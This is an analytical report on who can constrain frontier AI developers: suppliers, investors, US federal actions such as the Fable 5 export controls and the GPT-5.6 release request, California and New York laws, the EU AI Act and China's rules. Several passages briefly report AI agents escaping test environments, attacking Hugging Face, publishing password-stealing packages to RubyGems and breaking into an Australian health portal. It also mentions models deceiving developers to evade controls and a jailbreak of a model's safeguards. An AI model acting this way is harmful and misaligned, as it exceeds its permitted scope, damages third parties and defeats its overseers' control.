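Frontier AI depends on a few companies at almost every stage of its supply chain. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

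| Stage | Main suppliers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | None |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Samsung and Intel, for some chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Each other, if they have any to spare |
| Chip design | Nvidia | AMD; Google's and Amazon's own chips |
| Data centres for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Oracle, SpaceX and smaller companies |

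ASML could slow the whole industry by refusing to sell its chipmaking machines, but it would have trouble stopping any particular model. The machines make chips for many customers, and existing chips would keep running. A cloud company, by contrast, can quickly cut off a single customer, but that customer may be able to get computing power elsewhere.

The best-known refusals to supply customers followed government decisions. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the licence, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 after the United States tightened its export rules. No major supplier is publicly known to have cut off a leading American developer because it considered a model unsafe.

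Suppliers also have less drastic options, such as serving other customers first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. The cloud companies also control part of Anthropic's access to customers. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales and can see some of Anthropic's prices.

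Anthropic has protected itself by using several suppliers. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its May 2026 funding round lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's data centres. No single cloud company could therefore shut down all its work, though replacing five gigawatts could take years. OpenAI has also added suppliers, signing large contracts with Oracle and others since Microsoft stopped being its exclusive cloud provider in January 2025.

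SpaceX looks like the supplier with the strongest motive to refuse to supply Anthropic, because it owns xAI, a competitor. Anthropic's October filing lists commitments of at least $390 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Subtracting the other three companies' amounts leaves roughly $120 billion for SpaceX. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk could cancel to hurt a rival, but SpaceX would lose about $15 billion a year in payments.

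The other suppliers also have a financial reason to keep Anthropic growing. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Akamai, a cloud company, offered Anthropic a reward for buying more. *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that Anthropic earns the right to buy about 516,000 Akamai shares for each additional $1 billion it commits, in steps of $3 billion. The purchase price is fixed at about $111 a share, so the right becomes valuable if Akamai's share price rises.

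Outsiders can't see all of these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties, only four of which were named in both companies' documents. The prospectus does not name Akamai, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't ask the company for this money back. In that respect, a listing makes management more independent, at least until it needs to raise more.

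Going public also gives management a share price to worry about every day. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Employees who own shares can now see immediately how investors react to a delay, and a company that pays its staff partly in shares finds it harder to recruit when the price falls.

Preparations for the IPO may already have affected Anthropic's plans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the company was considering launching a model before the listing to counter OpenAI's momentum. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down a week earlier. The report relied on three unnamed sources, and Anthropic might have considered the launch even without a listing, because of competition with OpenAI.

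Outsiders clearly benefit from a listing because the company discloses more. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so it has a reason to describe its risks. In the November update, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. The public also learned of the delayed training run from the prospectus.

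Even companies with large profits are asking investors for more money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI, and Radar Digital reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion. Founders who control a company's shareholder votes may still have to persuade investors to buy its shares.

### Will capital let developers slow down?

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They reason that this spending assumes AI development will move fast. Suppliers have already built some of the computing capacity, which can't be undone, and investors have priced the rest on the same assumption.

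The financial incentive not to slow down is real but overstated. The founders of Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX can delay a model without losing a shareholder vote, and Anthropic did postpone a training run. With its present reserves, Anthropic could survive a delay of several months. A pause of several years would be much harder, because its payments rise after 2027 and it would need the revenue that new models were supposed to bring.

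Investors, too, care about more than speed. Before Anthropic's IPO filing, the research company PitchBook (2026) gave it 8.0 for governance but said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the details were public. PitchBook also expected investors to demand a discount if Anthropic had no credible plan to use more suppliers after 2029. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns shareholders its models could harm people, with consequences that could be costly for the company. A lawsuit or a ban reduces profits, so shareholders have a reason to pay for some precautions.

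But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. If a release had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion for the shareholders and $100 billion for the rest of the world. A delay that cost $5 billion and removed the danger would be well worth it for the world, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them.

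Investors who own shares in all the big AI companies might be more willing than founders to accept a slower race. Axios expects most institutions to end up in this position, much as an index fund does. They gain little when Anthropic takes a customer from Google, and a disaster would damage the rest of their portfolios. But they can't force a company to slow down if its founders hold most of the votes.

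## What can the US government make AI companies do?

The US government can force an American company to withdraw a model, and it can refuse to buy one. It can also ask a company to delay a release, and the company has good reason to agree. The Trump administration did all three in 2026, although no statute gives a federal agency the job of approving AI models. No official is publicly known to have decided whether a company could train a model.

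### From Mythos to the June order

Trump returned to office promising less regulation of AI. He revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers to report their largest training runs. In April 2026, the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led the administration to partly rethink its approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, spoke of a process that would let companies release such models only "after they've been proven safe". Trump withdrew one version of an executive order on AI amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

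The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, only invites companies to cooperate. The White House published its text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The government's access period comes before the partners' early access and can be shorter than 30 days, although news reports often call it a 30-day review before public release.

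The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to bind a private company. This order cites no statute for its review scheme and creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could still use another law to challenge an agency's action against it, and Congress could replace the scheme with a statute.

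### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

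The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known security holes, which other public models could also find. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to take them seriously. If so, Amazon helped to take a model off the market even though it has no votes in Anthropic. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason: military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might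 obtain the models.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

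### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive technology. Commerce can impose this requirement on a single company, privately and immediately, with an "is informed" letter. It has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Commerce's letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

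Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a rule about products that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the letter poorly, because the letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadians.

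Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. The law counts some transfers inside the United States as exports, such as giving a foreign engineer controlled source code. But a person using Fable gets answers to questions and never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which Commerce has traditionally treated as a service outside these rules. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that support this reading. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce control remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power.

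The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. If that works well enough, selling access to a model gives away part of the technology. The Harvard essay questions this argument. Export rules do not treat showing a foreigner compiled software as an export, although a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from it. Distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing source code, so the comparison is not conclusive.

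No court has settled the question either. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The case would have been harder to win because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts usually use to check whether an agency acted reasonably. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the constitution.

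Congress can ask questions more quickly than a court can rule. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the statute. The four members can't compel him to answer, though a committee could issue a subpoena.

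### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

Two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI had planned to offer the model to everyone on 26 June, but started with a limited preview. According to Quartz (2026), the preview was to include 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

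The request had no stated legal basis, and OpenAI could lawfully have refused it. It was also hard to challenge in court, since there was no order for a judge to strike down. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks, but it wrote in a post quoted by *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

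The June order gave officials 60 days to design a permanent arrangement. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, and leading companies accepted it at a meeting the next day. The administration did not publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold for covered models is classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and who has access to it.

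After the August meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models. The exemption is reasonable while those models are well behind the frontier. It would be riskier if one of them became very good at cyberattacks, because nobody can recall published weights.

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. OpenAI can plan a launch around rules it has read, while a start-up may have to ask the government whether its model is covered, then explain to investors why it can't give them a release date.

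### Voluntary, or licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to de facto licensing, meaning that companies must in practice get government approval even though no statute requires it. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created this system. But two weeks after Commerce punished Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. The administration's June order, however, states that companies take part voluntarily and that officials have no power to license models.

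The GPT-5.6 launch supports the think tank's view. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned open access and changed course at the government's request, so the request clearly affected the outcome. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that it expected a longer delay if it went ahead alone. This looks like power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, even though nobody is known to have threatened OpenAI, because what had happened to Anthropic made a threat unnecessary.

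The government's treatment of Anthropic is weaker evidence of licensing than its treatment of GPT-5.6. American car makers certify that their own cars meet safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect appears. Drug makers need approval before they sell a new drug. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had released Fable, so its action resembles a recall. Only GPT-5.6 resembles a new drug waiting for approval, and one case isn't enough to show that the US has a licensing system.

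Whether later reviews were voluntary depends on the framework, which is not public. The scheme is voluntary, as the administration says, if a developer can decline a review and release its model without reprisal, but not if officials treat a refusal as grounds for export controls. Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models makes the second more plausible. "De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 launch well, but there is too little public evidence so far to apply the term to every release since.

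Some people think the intervention was right, whatever it is called. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer sets out the case that export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as physical goods, and that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, they should stop access immediately and argue about the technical details later. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

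This is a good argument for a short emergency ban, but it is less persuasive for one that lasted 18 days and ended without a public finding. Nobody outside government can check whether the jailbreak was serious, or why Commerce left alone other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. Even if the government was right about the danger, the scheme would still be a licensing system rather than a voluntary one.

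The think tank worries more about favouritism. An administration could, for example, give the Republican National Committee access to a powerful model before an election and make the Democrats wait. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the list of trusted partners is secret, so the public might never find out if it did. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

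### The Pentagon as a customer

People suspected that politics played a part in the June ban because of an older dispute. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Amodei refused on the 26th.

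On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered it removed within 180 days. The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

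*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The court's majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national security work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The courts did examine this case, but the Washington ruling came almost seven months after Anthropic received notice of the designation. The export controls on Fable lasted 18 days. An administration can use a short-lived measure to get the concessions it wants before a judge rules on whether it was entitled to them.

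Like Bachrach and Baratz's sentry, Hegseth carried out his threat because it had failed to get him the concession he wanted. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. By the third quarter of 2026, it was bringing in $200 million in revenue in little more than a day. The full cost of refusing was higher than the contract, because the exclusion also applies to the Pentagon's contractors.

Other companies may find it harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* argues that the government's dispute with Anthropic showed every developer which safety commitments would survive political pressure. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work soon after the government moved against Anthropic. A developer with few other customers would have even more reason to agree.

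### Chips and tests

The government has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, Biden's administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped chip exports to many countries and controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. In June 2026, the department controlled access to two finished models by private letter.

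Chip policy has since become more of a negotiation. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Export controls can keep a foreign developer from buying the chips for a training run, but they do not stop an American developer from buying as many as it can afford and using them in the United States.

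The Commerce Department also tests models, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and after Mythos it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All the agreements provide for tests before release. The Technology Policy Institute had interpreted CAISI's creation, out of the former AI Safety Institute, as a decision that testing models before release was not the government's job, but that judgement now looks premature.

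CAISI can warn a developer or another agency, but it can't block a model. Cooperating with government testers also doesn't guarantee that a developer can keep selling its model. Anthropic reports that the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the Commerce Department still forced the model off the market.

### What the government leaves to companies

Most of these powers apply late in a model's development, or only to foreigners.

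| Decision | What the federal government can do |
|---|---|
| Funding | Block some foreign investors |
| Compute | Deny chips to foreign developers |
| Training run | Nothing specific to AI; developers need no permission |
| Rules of behaviour | Demand different terms for its own use, or buy elsewhere |
| Internal deployment | Bar foreign employees from using a model, as on 12 June |
| Release | Ask for a delay, with export controls in reserve |
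| Permitted uses | Prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes |
| Withdrawal | Force it through export controls, if the developer still holds the weights |

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, apparently by their own choice. The June order lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, but does not require it to ask or to wait for the answer before continuing. Commerce is not known to have tried to disrupt a training run, but it could perhaps do so by locking out a developer's foreign researchers, as the June letter did for two finished models.

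Several proposals in Congress would give some of these powers a clearer basis in law. A bipartisan draft from early June would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Lieu had also signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's use of export controls. The two positions are consistent if he objects to a shutdown power without clear rules.

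The Center for American Progress calls that bill and another, the Frontier Act, early attempts to address the problem. The center wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Both bills are still pending, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that has not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

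## What do US states, the European Union and China decide?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the most detailed American rules come from the states, especially California, where most of the leading developers are based. The European Union sets rules for any company that wants to sell there. China checks models before the public can use them. None of these governments requires developers to get permission for a training run.

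| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | Yes, within the EU, once the model is on the market |
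| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Depends on the law breached; includes suspension of the service | No | Yes, by refusing registration |

### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal deployment,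 and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects safety staff who warn the authorities.

SB 53 largely lets the developer decide what goes in its framework. The developer has to describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, but the law doesn't define what counts as too dangerous to release. If a developer releases a model that it promised in its framework to hold back, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. Anthropic earns that much revenue in under eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

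This gives companies a reason to promise less, and OpenAI's second, narrower framework may be an example.

Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and then asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took no position on any bill but recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to add its findings to his bill. Its recommendations on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting became law, but legislators weakened the bill's provisions on verification. According to CSIS, they added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers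 now only have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators also made concessions by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, making risk assessments of internal models confidential, and narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The narrower definition mattered within a year. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that SB 53 will often not cover an agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another company. Losing control of a model is reportable only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls may qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard for a developer to judge. It is also unclear whether the internal model mainly responsible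 for the attack on Hugging Face was large enough for the law to apply.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is now very similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California does, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Hochul. Illinois's legislature went further on verification in 2026 and approved a bill that requires outside evaluation.

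### California reconsiders

The escapes of 2026 changed Newsom's mind about some of what he had vetoed. In September he told state agencies to work out how to require a "kill switch" for emergencies (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November the agencies recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under their recommendations, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

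Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. One of them, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. Another, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that developers spend on AI research and delay the use of new models for that research. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 in *RTFB* (2026) and says its purpose is to slow progress. The bill would give California a power over development that no American government now has, and companies will presumably fight it at least as hard as they fought SB 1047.

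A court might act sooner. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the aim as freezing the companies' models. An injunction could do that, which SB 53 can't. But private plaintiffs under this statute normally have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the main complaint is about a disaster that hasn't happened.

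### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal one, and SB 53 includes a provision that it won't apply if Congress does so. In 2025, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A president can't override state laws by executive order. In December that year, Trump instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws he considered onerous.

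Two later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. The House draft of June 2026, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" during that time, and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

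In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in federal court. It too would override state laws. Neither proposal has passed.

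Overriding state law therefore doesn't always reduce regulation. The Senate plan would replace state laws that can't stop a model with a federal law that can. The House draft would do much less, and would prevent California from adopting most of what its agencies recommended in November.

### The European Union

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can add models below the threshold to this group. CSIS notes that the European rules cover the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that concern American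 legislators, and also large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, some 2,000 times California's maximum. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

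The EU has delayed other parts of the act through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. It moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. It moved the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The delay mostly helps companies that sell or use AI for these purposes. The amendments did not postpone the duties of frontier developers or the Commission's power to fine them.

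The clearest evidence so far of the model rules at work is that OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. LawAI points out that OpenAI may not have been required to. The act's definition of a serious incident mentions serious harm to property, which lawyers tend to read as physical property, and the attack damaged nothing physical. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords.

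It is also doubtful whether the act applies to models that never go on sale. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. According to LawAI, some lawyers believe that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development. Even on that view, the act cannot be enforced until the model launches, after its training run has ended.

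### Selling into a regulated market

A European regulator can't order a Californian company to change how it works in California, but it can make the change a condition of selling to the EU's roughly 450 million people. Suppose a developer expects $5 billion a year in profit from Europe. It has reason to follow a rule that costs it $1 billion a year, but would do better to leave if the rule cost $6 billion.

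Companies often apply European rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". Frontier AI fits this pattern only in part. A developer trains one expensive model for the whole world, so a safety test it runs to meet EU rules also covers the model used in Texas. But the developer can easily choose a different launch date for each country or switch off a feature in some of them.

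Developers have repeatedly delayed, withheld or withdrawn products in Europe because of regulation. Google opened its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in most of the world, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked questions. In 2024 Meta withheld the Llama models that could interpret images from users in the EU, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 when the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

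These cases mostly concerned privacy law rather than the AI Act, but companies and regulators bargain in the same way under both. Italy got a change from OpenAI because the company wanted access to the Italian market and the change took little effort. Meta's decision deprived European businesses of a useful tool and did little for safety elsewhere, since people outside Europe could still download the weights.

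### China

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials test the model and can refuse it, although they call the process a filing. By March 2025 they had registered 346 services.

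Much of the assessment concerns what a model will say. Services must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical document, developers had to show that their model refused at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of acceptable ones, so a model that refused everything would fail. The public list of registered services can't show how many answers developers removed before they applied. Such removals are an example of the anticipated reactions that Bachrach and Baratz described.

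The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so the regulator has no formal say over a training run. The Communist Party and the state have other ways to influence training. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech less than two weeks earlier, and large Chinese technology companies have since known that a public quarrel with Beijing might damage their business.

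The state influences developers more directly through their supply of chips. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Beijing wants them to buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, while American export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips. A developer restricted by both governments may have to train a smaller model or wait.

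Even so, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear to make most technical and commercial decisions themselves. DeepSeek was financed by its founder's hedge fund, and no public evidence suggests that officials told it to train R1, the model whose low cost led American stocks to fall in January 2025. The Financial Times reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that it returned to Nvidia's after technical failures. All three companies have published the weights of major models, but Alibaba has kept some of its best ones private, which suggests that the choice is commercial. Beijing has favoured open models, so nobody knows how much freedom these companies would have if it began to oppose them.

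### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries host no frontier developer and have little say before a model is released. A few supply something developers need, as Taiwan does with chips. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000. CSIS found that the Global South was conspicuously absent from the process that shaped the American and European rules.

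These governments can still block a service. Indonesia and Malaysia did so in January 2026 after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both restored access within weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. But a ban protects a country only from products offered to its own people. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and no Australian law could have required OpenAI to ask the government before running the agent.

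### Do these laws change what developers do?

Sceptics argue that legislators mostly wrote down what the leading companies were already doing. SB 53's opening findings partly support this, since they state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It also doubts that the EU's rules shaped the American ones. The laws are similar because the same few companies, academics and campaign groups advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a training run because of any of these laws.

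A legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary one. In 2025 xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a safety framework and faced no penalty. Under SB 53, a large developer without a framework breaks the law, and one that misdescribes its precautions can face a lawsuit. Employees have a protected way to report either violation. Smaller or less careful companies may have to change a good deal, even if the law requires nothing new of the most careful ones. OpenAI might not have told any European regulator about the Hugging Face attack if the AI Act had not created a regulator to receive such reports.

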